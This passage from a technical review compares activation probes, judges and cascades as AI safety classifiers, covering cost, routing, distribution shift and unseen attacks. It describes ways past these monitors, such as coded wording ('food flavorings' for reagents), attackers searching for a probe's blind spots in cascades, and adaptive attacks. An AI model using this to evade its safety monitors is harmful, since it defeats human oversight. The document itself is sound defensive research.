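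The 0.6% figure doesn't include the price of the extra GPU. Five GPUs with the probe produced slightly less than four without it, so output per GPU fell by about 20%. Running the probe on the same GPU as the model is cheaper unless one extra GPU can score the output of several copies of the model.

Going by parameter counts, the probe adds about 0.0015% to Beam's operations per token, which would suggest almost no slowdown. The measured loss of 4.8% is about 3,000 times larger, probably because most of it comes from moving data, scheduling and waiting for scores. A team should therefore measure a probe's overhead on its own servers instead of relying on operation counts. Even so, a 4.8% loss is small compared with the compute needed for a capable judge to read everything.

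### Labels, retraining and falling prices

Estimates of running costs leave out the cost of building the probe, and labelling is usually the largest part of that. For the Iris probe, a judge made several calls for each of about a million chunks from some 52,000 sessions. If it averaged ten calls per chunk, labelling the training set cost about as much as running a one-call judge on every chunk of 520,000 live sessions. A company that used the probe instead of that judge would recover the labelling cost in about half a day if it had a million sessions a day, but in about 17 months if it had 1,000.

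When the company replaces the monitored model, it can keep the labels but has to run the training texts through the new model to fit a new probe. The Iris probe's training texts total 2.1 billion tokens. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found it faster to recompute activations during training than to store and reload them. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe for Gemini on prompts of up to a million tokens, the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory, and training cost 22 times as much as on short prompts.

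Most probes are far cheaper to build than these. McKenzie and colleagues spent about $7,000 on computing for their whole project, including failed experiments and all the judges and fine-tuned models they compared.

Falling prices for model calls would weaken the financial case for a probe. Suppose the price of running a judge of fixed quality fell tenfold every year. If a company's traffic stayed the same, everything it would ever spend on such a judge would add up to

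1 / ln 10 = 0.43 years

of spending at today's price, or about 159 days. The company with 1,000 sessions a day would then never recover the cost of a million labelled chunks. It would need about 3,300 sessions a day to break even. Prices may fall more slowly than this, and traffic may well grow. A company may also have to keep buying better judges as attackers improve. But a small operator that is deciding whether to build a large training set should take next year's judge prices into account.

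Joshua Engels, who worked on the Gemini probes, thinks a language model is a better choice than a probe for most classification tasks. He makes an exception for monitors that must run very fast, use very little compute, and can read the activations of a model that is already running. He would also consider a probe when nobody can trust the model's own answers, as in tests for deception, or when the model has the relevant knowledge but no prompt elicits it reliably. When prompts fail in this way, labelled examples can convey the task better than an instruction. He also makes an exception for calibration, because a model's activations sometimes reflect its uncertainty better than its answers do.

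For a company that screens millions of requests, cost is the clearest of these reasons. Labelled examples may also help when experts apply a policy consistently but can't easily write it down. A team with modest traffic and a clear written policy has neither reason and should probably start with a judge.

### Between a probe and a separate model

Some designs reuse most of the monitored model's computation but add more of their own than a linear probe does. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several of them at Anthropic in 2025. They trained every classifier except a prompted baseline on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The separate classifiers were smaller models from the same family, which took 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation to run as the monitored model.

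The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts. Some used disguises absent from the training data, and 2,500 came from people who had attacked other Anthropic classifiers. The researchers averaged recall over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counted as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

| Classifier | Rough cost, as a share of the main model's | Performance |
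|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Linear probe after an added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | About equal to the 25% classifier |

All the costs in this table except the 3% are illustrative, because the real ones depend on confidential details of the model. The first two probes were trained the same way and differ only in how they pool token scores, so pooling accounts for the gap between them.

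Retraining one layer worked much better than a linear probe, and retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear further gain. The retrained layer did worse than the separate classifiers on data like its training data, but about as well on the unfamiliar test prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this is because the larger model underneath it generalises better. A company that can accept a few per cent of extra computation may therefore do better to retrain a layer than to improve its probe.

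The small classifiers in this comparison might have done better with longer training, and nobody attacked any of the classifiers directly. Every trained classifier learned from 70,000 labels, so the results don't show which design would work best with a few hundred.

Another intermediate design reuses the draft head, a small extra layer that many recent models include to generate text faster. The head guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) turns this head into a classifier by feeding it between one and five learned vectors in place of the next tokens and passing its output to a linear classifier. Training adjusts only the learned vectors and the linear classifier, roughly 16,000 to 20,000 numbers in all. Because the head has already processed the conversation, each additional classification task adds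 less than 1% to the computation.

Zhang and colleagues tested the draft-head classifier on unsafe prompts in several languages. With Qwen3.5-27B as the main model, it classified 78.2% of 500 test prompts correctly, compared with 78.1% for GPT-5.4-mini used as a judge, 74.5% for Qwen3Guard and 67.3% for Llama Guard 3. The classifier was trained on 10,000 labelled prompts from the same dataset, while the other three were given none of them. Given that advantage, its accuracy is modest, but matching a small judge is a good result for cost. The method also needs a good draft head. It scored about 65% on MiniCPM4.1-8B, whose head was trained separately after the main model.

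### How a cascade saves money

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one on selected cases only. Its average cost per text is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ is the cost of the second, and f is the share of texts that go on to the second stage. Because nearly all real traffic is harmless, f is almost the same as the first stage's false-positive rate. Those false alarms cost computation but don't block anyone, so the first stage can have a much lower threshold than a classifier that works alone. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a false-positive rate of 20% to 40% could be acceptable for a first stage.

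In the example below, running the second stage on one text costs 100 units.

| First stage | Its cost | Share sent on | Average cost per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Classifier a third the size | 33.3 | 10% | 43.3 |
| Probe | 0.1 | 40% | 40.1 |
| Probe | 0.1 | 10% | 10.1 |
| Probe | 0.1 | 5.5% | 5.6 |

When the first stage is itself a language model, it soon becomes the main expense. In the second row it accounts for 77% of the total, and even sending nothing on to the second stage would save only another 10 units. With a probe in front, nearly all the cost comes from f, so lowering the probe's false-positive rate directly reduces the total. In the third row, a very cautious probe with a 40% false-positive rate makes the cascade cost about four times as much as it does at 10%, though still 60% less than running the second stage on everything.

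Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested cascades with different first stages and a fully trained copy of the main model as the second. Both the moving-average probe and the retrained layer cut compute more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance. The retrained layer generally did better, but the probe was the best choice when the whole system could add no more than 5% to the main model's compute. A cascade also delays only the texts that reach its second stage.

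### Which cases go to the judge

The three main studies of cascades that start with a probe use different rules for choosing the cases to send on.

| Study | Cases sent to the second stage | Final score for those cases |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | A fixed share, closest to the median probe score | Average of the two scores |
| Kramár and colleagues | Those between a lower and an upper threshold | The judge's verdict alone |
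| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Those above one threshold | 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit |

In the high-stakes study, McKenzie and colleagues varied the share of conversations sent from the probe to a second-stage model from 10% to 100%. The cascades typically matched the AUROC of the second-stage model alone with a third to a half of the compute. For example, sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned 8B model worked as well as sending all of them. Adding a probe to the best judge, the prompted 70B model, reduced compute but didn't raise its best score.

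The paper's median routing rule suits its test sets, where half of the conversations were high-stakes and the median score therefore fell among the doubtful cases. It would fail on ordinary traffic. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the median conversation is obviously harmless, and the rule would send the judge conversations about recipes and homework. The paper reports that sending the highest-scoring cases to the judge worked less consistently than the median rule, but that result also comes from balanced data, so both rules need testing on data with a realistic share of harmful conversations.

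The Gemini team's rule avoids this problem by fixing two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts below the lower threshold pass, prompts above the upper one are flagged, and only those in between go to the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues measured a weighted error in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. It was 2.64% for the probe and 2.04% for the judge. A cascade that called the judge on 8% of prompts had a lower error than either. The paper also reports a cascade with a lower error than the judge at about one-fiftieth of the judge's cost.

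If both figures describe the same setting, the prompts sent to the judge must have cost only about a quarter as much as the average prompt. This is possible because the test prompts ranged from very short to hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The evidence supports the claim that the cascade is about as accurate as the judge and far cheaper. It doesn't establish that the cascade is more accurate, because the error bars overlap for most settings and the researchers found the best setting by comparing results on the test data.

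Cascades with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge beat those with the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the researchers counted Pro's reasoning tokens as free.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

The most tested cascade is the one Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built for Claude. It followed three earlier systems, all meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Attackers got past it by having the model use a code, such as calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the reply looked harmless on its own. The researchers then switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. This made codes easier to spot but raised the cost by half, so they put a classifier about a third as expensive in front of it. In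 the final system, a linear probe replaced that classifier as the first stage.

To compare the systems, Anthropic paid people to attack them. An attack counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious attacks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
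| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Smaller exchange classifier, then larger | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier and probe together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reported compute figures agree well with the cascade formula. The third system sent about 10% of traffic to its second stage and the fourth about 5.5%. These rates correspond to 43.3 and 5.6 units in the earlier example, so the formula predicts a nearly eightfold reduction, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report about eightfold. They also report a 40-fold reduction compared with the exchange classifier, but not all of it is due to the probe, because they say that updating the large classifier alone cut its compute by a factor of three.

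Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that its system adds roughly 1% to the main model's computation, down from 23.7% for the company's first published version. It also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The comparison in the table is less favourable, because the researchers' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the final system refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it.

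The attack results are encouraging but don't establish that the final system is the hardest to break. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 serious attacks, with about a 12% chance of producing no more than one. At the third system's rate, that chance would be about 50%. The researchers also changed the payment rules and half of the questions during testing. The safer conclusion is that replacing the small classifier with a probe made the system much cheaper without making it clearly easier to attack.

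The team also tested the classifiers separately on about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, with each threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The all-layer probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than either alone or the two classifiers combined, but the researchers chose each pair's weights on the test data. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 provided the probe's labels, so although the probe was cheap to run, it again depended on an expensive model during training.

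### Why different mistakes help

Combining two classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each classifier's score is a signal plus random noise of the same size, and ρ is the correlation between the two noises. Averaging the scores leaves the signal unchanged and multiplies the variance of the noise by

(1 + ρ) / 2.

In an invented example, each classifier's average scores for harmful and harmless texts are two standard deviations apart, and each classifier catches 37% of harmful texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

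| Correlation between the classifiers' noise | Recall of the average at 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.0 | 69% |

Two language models fine-tuned on the same data are likely to be near the top of this table. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared how a probe and two classifiers, one larger than the other, ranked attacks. The probe's ranking correlated less with the larger classifier's ranking than the smaller classifier's ranking did, although all three learned from the same kind of data. In the high-stakes study, combining the probe with a fine-tuned 1B model improved the results, even though the 1B model was worse than the probe.

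A cascade can benefit when its stages make different mistakes, even without averaging their scores, because it flags a harmless text only if both stages get it wrong. Suppose the probe sends on 5% of harmless texts and the judge wrongly flags 0.5%. If their mistakes are independent, the cascade wrongly flags only 0.025%. If the probe sends on 98% of harmful texts and the judge catches 90% of those, recall falls only from 90% to 88%. The operator can then lower the judge's threshold to catch more harmful texts and still have fewer false alarms than the judge would have alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw an effect of this kind, with some cascades slightly outperforming their second stage alone.

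### Harmful texts that the first stage clears

This benefit can disappear when an attacker is trying to evade detection. A harmful text that the probe clears never reaches the judge, so the cascade's recall can't be higher than the probe's. If the attacker finds a phrasing that the probe catches only 20% of the time, the cascade will catch at most 20% of such requests, even if the judge would have recognised all of them. It helps little that the probe and judge make independent mistakes on a fixed test set, because the attacker can search for the probe's mistakes and repeat them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues raise this objection to their own results.

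Lowering the first threshold helps against known attacks. In their cascade of two classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set it low enough to flag the vast majority of their recorded attacks. Experts working outside the paid programme still found attacks later that worked across all the target questions, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. Anthropic argues that a probe makes a better first stage because an attacker can't easily control a model's activations. Finding only one serious attack on the final system is consistent with that, but the numbers are too small to confirm it. The Gemini team's rule also leaves the probe's confident false alarms uncorrected, because the judge never sees the prompts that the probe scores highest.

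An operator can look for missed attacks by sending the judge a random sample of cleared texts. Checking 1% of them would raise the cost of the probe cascade in the earlier example from 5.6 to about 6.5 units. A single attack that got past the probe would still have a 99% chance of going unchecked. But if an attacker used the same trick 300 times, there would be a 95% chance that the sample included at least one of those texts, which the operator could then label and add to the probe's training data.

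## Changes in length, language and source of text

A probe can also miss harmful text when nobody is trying to evade it. This can happen when users start pasting whole code repositories into their prompts, new customers write in other languages, or a company connects its model to people's e-mail. These changes don't alter what counts as harmful, but the probe can fail if it learned to detect something that merely correlated with harm in its training data.

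A probe may rely on such a cue even when the activations also represent harm itself. In an invented example, one direction of the activation stands for harm and has the value +1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones. Another stands for format and has the value +3 for short commands and −3 for e-mails. In the training data, every harmful text is a short command and every harmless text is an e-mail. Many pairs of weights separate such data perfectly, and the regularisation penalty favours the pair with the smallest w₁² + w₂². If the probe has to reach a logit of 5 on harmful texts, then

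w₁ + 3w₂ = 5, which gives w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1.5.

Format now contributes 4.5 of the logit and harm only 0.5. A harmful e-mail gets a logit of 0.5 − 4.5 = −4 and a score of 0.02.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a linear classifier used Llama-3.1-8B's activations to identify which of 17 datasets a prompt came from, with 89% accuracy.

A prompted judge is less likely to rely on misleading cues such as length, because it isn't fitted to examples in which harmful texts happen to be short commands. Its instruction describes the harm, and that description can apply to an e-mail as well as to a command. But a judge can still miss a short request in a very long text or perform worse in some languages. An instruction written for chat messages may also fail to cover commands hidden in an e-mail. Guard models learn from labelled examples, so they can pick up misleading cues just as probes can.

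### Prompts of nearly a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues designed their Gemini study to measure shifts of this kind. Their training set had 3,175 examples, made up of 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and only 41 multi-turn attacks. They set each probe's threshold on other short prompts. The ordinary prompts in the test set were all about coding, unlike those used to set the threshold, none of which were.

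The test set also included long prompts, which most of the probes had not been trained on. The researchers made these prompts by attaching several code repositories to a request. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

The table compares five probes with two prompted judges. The last column is the weighted error described earlier, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. That column also covers tests not shown in the table, including two sets of jailbreaks.

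| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, highest window (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
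| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Applying the stated weights directly to the published error rates gives higher totals than the paper's, including 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Flash. The selected probe still ranks second to Flash, ahead of Flash Lite and the mean-pooled probe.

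Most of the improvement on long attacks came from pooling. The selected probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, then computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens:

v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ.

Here vⱼ is how harmful token j looks, αⱼ is its weight, and both sums cover the ten tokens ending at position t. The probe's score is the highest v̄ₜ in the prompt. In an ordinary attention probe the sums cover the whole prompt, so a harmful request of 20 tokens can be averaged with hundreds of thousands of others. With the window, each harmful token is averaged with only nine others.

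Taking a maximum also raises more false alarms on long prompts, as the two linear probes in the table show. Kramár and colleagues trained both the same way and changed only the pooling at test time. With the highest moving average instead of the mean, the probe caught nearly all the long attacks, but false alarms on long harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.6% and the weighted error got worse. One design that took the maximum over single tokens missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

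Training on long prompts also solved the problem and gave a slightly lower weighted error than the selected probe, but it took 22 times as much compute. A team that retrains its probe often would probably prefer the new pooling. On 12 public datasets where the test texts resembled the training texts, the ordinary attention probe did as well as any other design, so the new pooling is mainly useful when prompts in use are longer than those in training.

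There is only weak evidence that the selected probe, which missed 3.0% of long attacks, is better than Flash, which missed 6.1%. The percentages fit a test set of 231 long attacks, which would mean 7 misses for the probe and 14 for Flash. The researchers also selected this probe after seeing its test results, and they had designed its pooling with long prompts in mind. The result shows that a team can prepare a probe for a shift it knows about, but it is less informative about how probes handle shifts that nobody anticipated.

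Flash Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones with the same instruction, so a written policy alone doesn't keep a judge accurate on long texts. A more capable judge did much better on them.

### Conversations that turn harmful gradually

The multi-turn attacks begin with innocent or ambiguous questions about security and become openly malicious over several turns. The selected probe and Flash had the same miss rate on short attacks, but the probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash did.

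Part of Flash's lead came from flagging more conversations in general. It flagged 20% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, while the selected probe flagged 11%, though there seem to have been only 61 such conversations. The linear probe with the moving average had the lowest miss rate in the table (5.4%), but it flagged 75% of these harmless conversations, which would make it useless for this purpose.

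Multi-turn attacks may be hard for the selected probe to detect because the harm often depends on how the turns combine. The probe's score for a ten-token window can reflect an earlier turn only if the activations in that window carry information about it. A judge processes the conversation with an instruction to assess harm already in its prompt, so it can check for connections between turns.

### Other languages and formats

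Tillman and Mossing tested whether probes transfer across languages and formats, using their expert-labelled passages on harassment and violence. They divided the passages into English and non-English, and separately into multi-turn chats and other text. For each split, they trained probes on one part and tested them on both, with training sets of many sizes.

This gave four comparisons, one for each combination of harm and shift. The researchers took probes with equal AUROCs on the familiar part and compared them on the unfamiliar part. Prompted probing, which appends a question and reads the activation at its end, matched or beat the plain last-token probe in all four comparisons. Probes that took the maximum over sparse-autoencoder features did worse than the plain probe in two. The methods differed most clearly when the researchers trained on English and tested on other languages, where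 prompted probes did well and sparse-autoencoder probes did poorly. The methods performed more alike on the format shift.

These results help in choosing a type of probe, but they don't show how much accuracy a probe loses when the language changes. The paper gives the results only as plots, and some probes scored higher on the unfamiliar part, probably because its passages were easier. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the format shift, since the main text describes training on chats but a caption describes training on single prompts and testing on multi-turn conversations.

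*When Benchmarks Lie* includes a harder set of 1,034 jailbreak prompts in several languages. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 16 other datasets, caught 56% of them. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, probes caught 50% or 78%, depending on the layer. These prompts differ from the training data in style as well as language, so language may not be the main reason for the misses. A team with users in many languages would need labelled examples in those languages to find out.

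### Leaving out a whole dataset

An ordinary test set hides these failures because a random split puts texts from every source into both training and test data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all sources but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each source.

Suppose a team has four datasets: questions about weapons, questions about cooking, phishing e-mails and office e-mails. A probe that had only learned to recognise the four datasets would score 100% on a random split. If the team held out the phishing e-mails, the only e-mails left in training would be harmless, so the probe would label every phishing e-mail harmless and score 0%. If the team held out the office e-mails instead, the probe would label them all harmful and again score 0%. A probe that detected harm itself would score about the same on a held-out dataset as on a random split.

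*When Benchmarks Lie* applies this method to 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary text. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when each dataset was held out in turn. Across the four models tested, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Part of the drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes, since a score of 0.7 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.7 from another.

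Accuracy on single datasets avoids that complication. Six of them came with official test sets, which allows this comparison for the probe on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy with the same source in training | Accuracy with the source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
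| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless e-mails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated contexts and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions, and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples, so small gaps mean little. But accuracy fell by 17 to 25 points on four of the six datasets. On the Enron e-mails, false alarms rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A company that relied on the ordinary test result when connecting its model to an e-mail system would get about 20 times as many false alarms as it expected.

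Which held-out datasets a probe handles poorly also depends on the model. InjecAgent is a set of injections hidden in the results of software tools. When it was held out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks, while the probe on Qwen3.5-2B caught none. A team therefore can't assume that a probe will transfer well just because a similar probe did on another model.

*When Benchmarks Lie* also reports seven attempts to close the gap without new data, such as giving small datasets more weight or removing the directions that identify the dataset. The best attempt raised average accuracy by 0.7 points. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points. This removal raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of injections and lowered it by 34 on another. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that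 identify an attack, so removing the misleading cue also removes useful information.

### A probe against two guards and a judge

Zenity, the company behind this work, sells security for AI agents. Zenity Labs' blog post *Looking Inside* compares the probe with Llama Guard 3, Prompt Guard 2 (Meta's small classifier for injections and jailbreaks) and a prompted judge. The judge is Llama-3.1-8B, the same model whose activations the probe reads. The figures below are from *When Benchmarks Lie*, and those for the probe come from leave-one-dataset-out tests. Every row except the last shows recall.

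| Type of text | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Prompted Llama | Probe, threshold 0.5 | Probe, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 37% | 97% | 86% | 70% | 65% |
| Jailbreaks | 49% | 29% | 60% | 71% | 60% |
| Injections in e-mails, code and tables | 37% | 27% | 7% | 67% | 53% |
| Injections in tool results | – | – | 22% | 99% | 92% |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 100% | 15% | 32% | 79% | 69% |
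| Mixed | 55% | 39% | 74% | 83% | 75% |
| Harmless text flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 3.7% |

On harmful requests, the prompted judge did better than the probe, catching 86% to the probe's 70% and raising fewer false alarms. This contradicts the blog post's statement that the judge did worse in every category. On jailbreaks, the judge and the probe at its stricter threshold were about equal. The probe was clearly better on injections and attempts to extract secrets.

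Some of the probe's advantage comes from how the judge was prompted. On a smaller test, naming indirect injection in the prompt raised the judge's recall on injections from 11% to 23.5%, and adding three examples raised it to 46%. The probe caught 68% at nearly the same false-positive rate, about 3.5%. However, the judge was an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 with only three examples, while the probe had about 100,000 labelled prompts, including other injections. Llama Guard's recall on injections was low because Meta trained it to recognise harmful content, not hijacked instructions.

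Judges can also fail on particular sources of text. The version of the prompt that caught 93% of injections, mentioned earlier, told the model to act as a security analyst. It also flagged 91% of the harmless e-mails in one dataset, a problem that testing only on chat messages might not have revealed.

### What the probe recognises instead of harm

Leave-one-dataset-out tests show that probes lose accuracy on new sources, but don't show which cues the probes were using. Wang and colleagues looked for those cues directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content in prompts while keeping the phrasing. Their probes still classified the rewritten prompts as malicious.

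In the first transfer test, probes were trained on everyday instructions and one collection of harmful questions, then tested on two other harmful collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on text from the training sources, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in the new collections, depending on the model and training set. Probes on larger models did no better, and reading a different layer or using a base model didn't solve the problem.

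Recall near zero is worse than guessing, and we would expect it from the e-mail example when a cue points the wrong way. Training on more sources helps a lot, but how much depends on the test dataset. Wang's probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench, while the probe in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained on 16 other datasets, caught 91%. On HarmBench, recall rose only from 8% or 29% to 43%.

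Single words also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, all of which contain alarming words. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the same models whether prompts were harmful, the models caught at least 96.5% of HarmBench and AdvBench and flagged at most 0.2% of the everyday instructions. The models could therefore recognise these requests as harmful, but the probes had not captured that information. The comparison favours the prompted models, however, because it leaves out XSTest and the harmless rewrites, which were the hardest cases for the probes.

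David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, extended prompted probing to three open models and 13 datasets, again holding out one dataset at a time. After the user's message, they added a short instruction to begin the reply by naming the input's class, and read the activation at the end of the instruction. This raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, where the plain probe had little room to improve. The server can reuse its computation for the message, so the method processes only 29 extra tokens, which takes much less compute than processing the whole text a second time.

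The instruction worked about as well when it called the classes "A" and "B" as when it called them "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin argue that the gain therefore doesn't come from attack-related words. That is true of the words in the instruction, but the probe may still rely on alarming words in the user's message. They acknowledge that their results don't show that the probe detects actual harmfulness. Naming the real classes helped at a false-positive rate of 1%, so an operator has no reason to leave the names out.

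*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether probes could separate harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic. For each of five models, Schwarz fitted a difference-of-means probe to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, then set the threshold to catch 95% of other harmful requests. The main test used 70 pairs, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic and in similar wording, such as a request to deploy malware and one to analyse it after an attack.

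| Test | AUROC of the probes | AUROC of word and character classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Broad mix of harmful and harmless requests | 0.996–0.999 | 0.976–0.987 |
| Pairs on the same topic | 0.701–0.860 | 0.535–0.567 |

The probes had learned more than vocabulary, since classifiers trained on the same requests but given only words or characters performed close to chance on the pairs. Within a pair, the probes gave the harmful request the higher score 83% to 93% of the time. But scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked well. At the original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of their harmless partners. Other classifiers trained on the same activations flagged at most 21% of the harmless partners but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

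Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, on which Wang's probes had done badly. So a probe can do well on XSTest and still block most legitimate requests about a dangerous topic. A team that serves security engineers or doctors should test its probe on their requests, since a general set of harmless prompts may not reveal the problem.

### What a few labels from the new setting repair

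New labels help most when they contradict the misleading cue. In the invented example at the start of this section, one harmful e-mail would be enough to correct the probe. To reach a logit of 5 on that e-mail as well as on the harmful commands, the probe needs w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 0, so it stops using format. Real activations are noisy and contain many cues, so a real probe needs more examples, but the same reasoning applies.

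Schwarz's pairs suggest that a new threshold alone may not be enough. When Schwarz kept the original probes and used the pairs only to choose a new threshold, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still 23% to 33%. For three of the models, training new classifiers on the pairs lowered that average to between 4% and 11%, with AUROCs of 0.98 or higher. Each training run used about 56 pairs (112 labels). Classifiers trained this way also reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on two other collections of pairs.

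The probes may again have improved partly by learning vocabulary. Classifiers that used only words or characters reached an AUROC of about 0.95 when trained on the same 70 pairs. Language models wrote the candidate pairs and may have used certain words more often in the legitimate requests. The new labels taught the probes to separate pairs of this kind, but real requests from professionals might be harder to classify.

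Adding one kind of harmless example to a probe's training data mostly reduces the false alarms caused by the cue those examples contradict. Kale and Vishwanath added different sets of harmless examples to the training data of their prompt-injection probes and measured the false alarms. The table gives medians over six models.

| Added to the training data | Injection-free conversations flagged | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
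|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% |
| Injection-free conversations | 22% | 89% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Both | 16% | 9% |

The repair carried over only partly to applications that the probes had never seen. In these applications, probes trained on the full set of additions still flagged few harmless texts, but at the default threshold they caught only 58% of injections written as plain text, compared with 96% in familiar applications. Their scores were lower overall in the new applications, so a lower threshold would recover some of the missed attacks. Setting that threshold requires only ordinary traffic from the new application, as it does after a model update. How well the probes separated attacks from harmless text still varied a lot between models.

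Labels from a related source can also help, if the source is similar enough. *When Benchmarks Lie* found that a probe trained without either AdvBench or HarmBench caught 45% of their harmful requests. When only one was held out at a time, the probe caught 71%, although the other dataset added only 400 or 520 examples to a training set of about 100,000. For prompt injections, the gain from the same change was less than one point, perhaps because the injection datasets use different formats.

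A few dozen labels are sometimes enough to improve a probe, as 32 deployment conversations did for the high-stakes probe. But the selected Gemini probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks after training on 41 examples of such attacks. Kramár and colleagues didn't train a version without those examples, so it isn't clear how much the examples helped.

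## Attack styles absent from the training data

Labels from a new setting can restore a classifier's accuracy, but when an attacker first uses a new attack style, nobody has labelled any examples of it. A probe that beat a judge with few labels may not beat it on the new attack. Researchers have tested this only indirectly, because most of the probes they have tried on unfamiliar attacks had thousands of training labels.

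### New templates, held-out styles and adaptive attackers

A jailbreak usually combines a harmful request with a disguise, such as a role-play scene. Papers use "unseen attack" for several tests that differ a lot in difficulty:

- A new-template test uses a familiar kind of disguise in new words. The classifier might have trained on fifty role-play scenes and then meet a fifty-first.
- A held-out-style test uses a kind of disguise that the training data doesn't contain at all. The classifier might have trained only on role-play and then meet requests in another language.
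- An adaptive test lets the attacker see the classifier's verdicts and revise the attack after each failure.

Adaptive attacks make every type of classifier miss more, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

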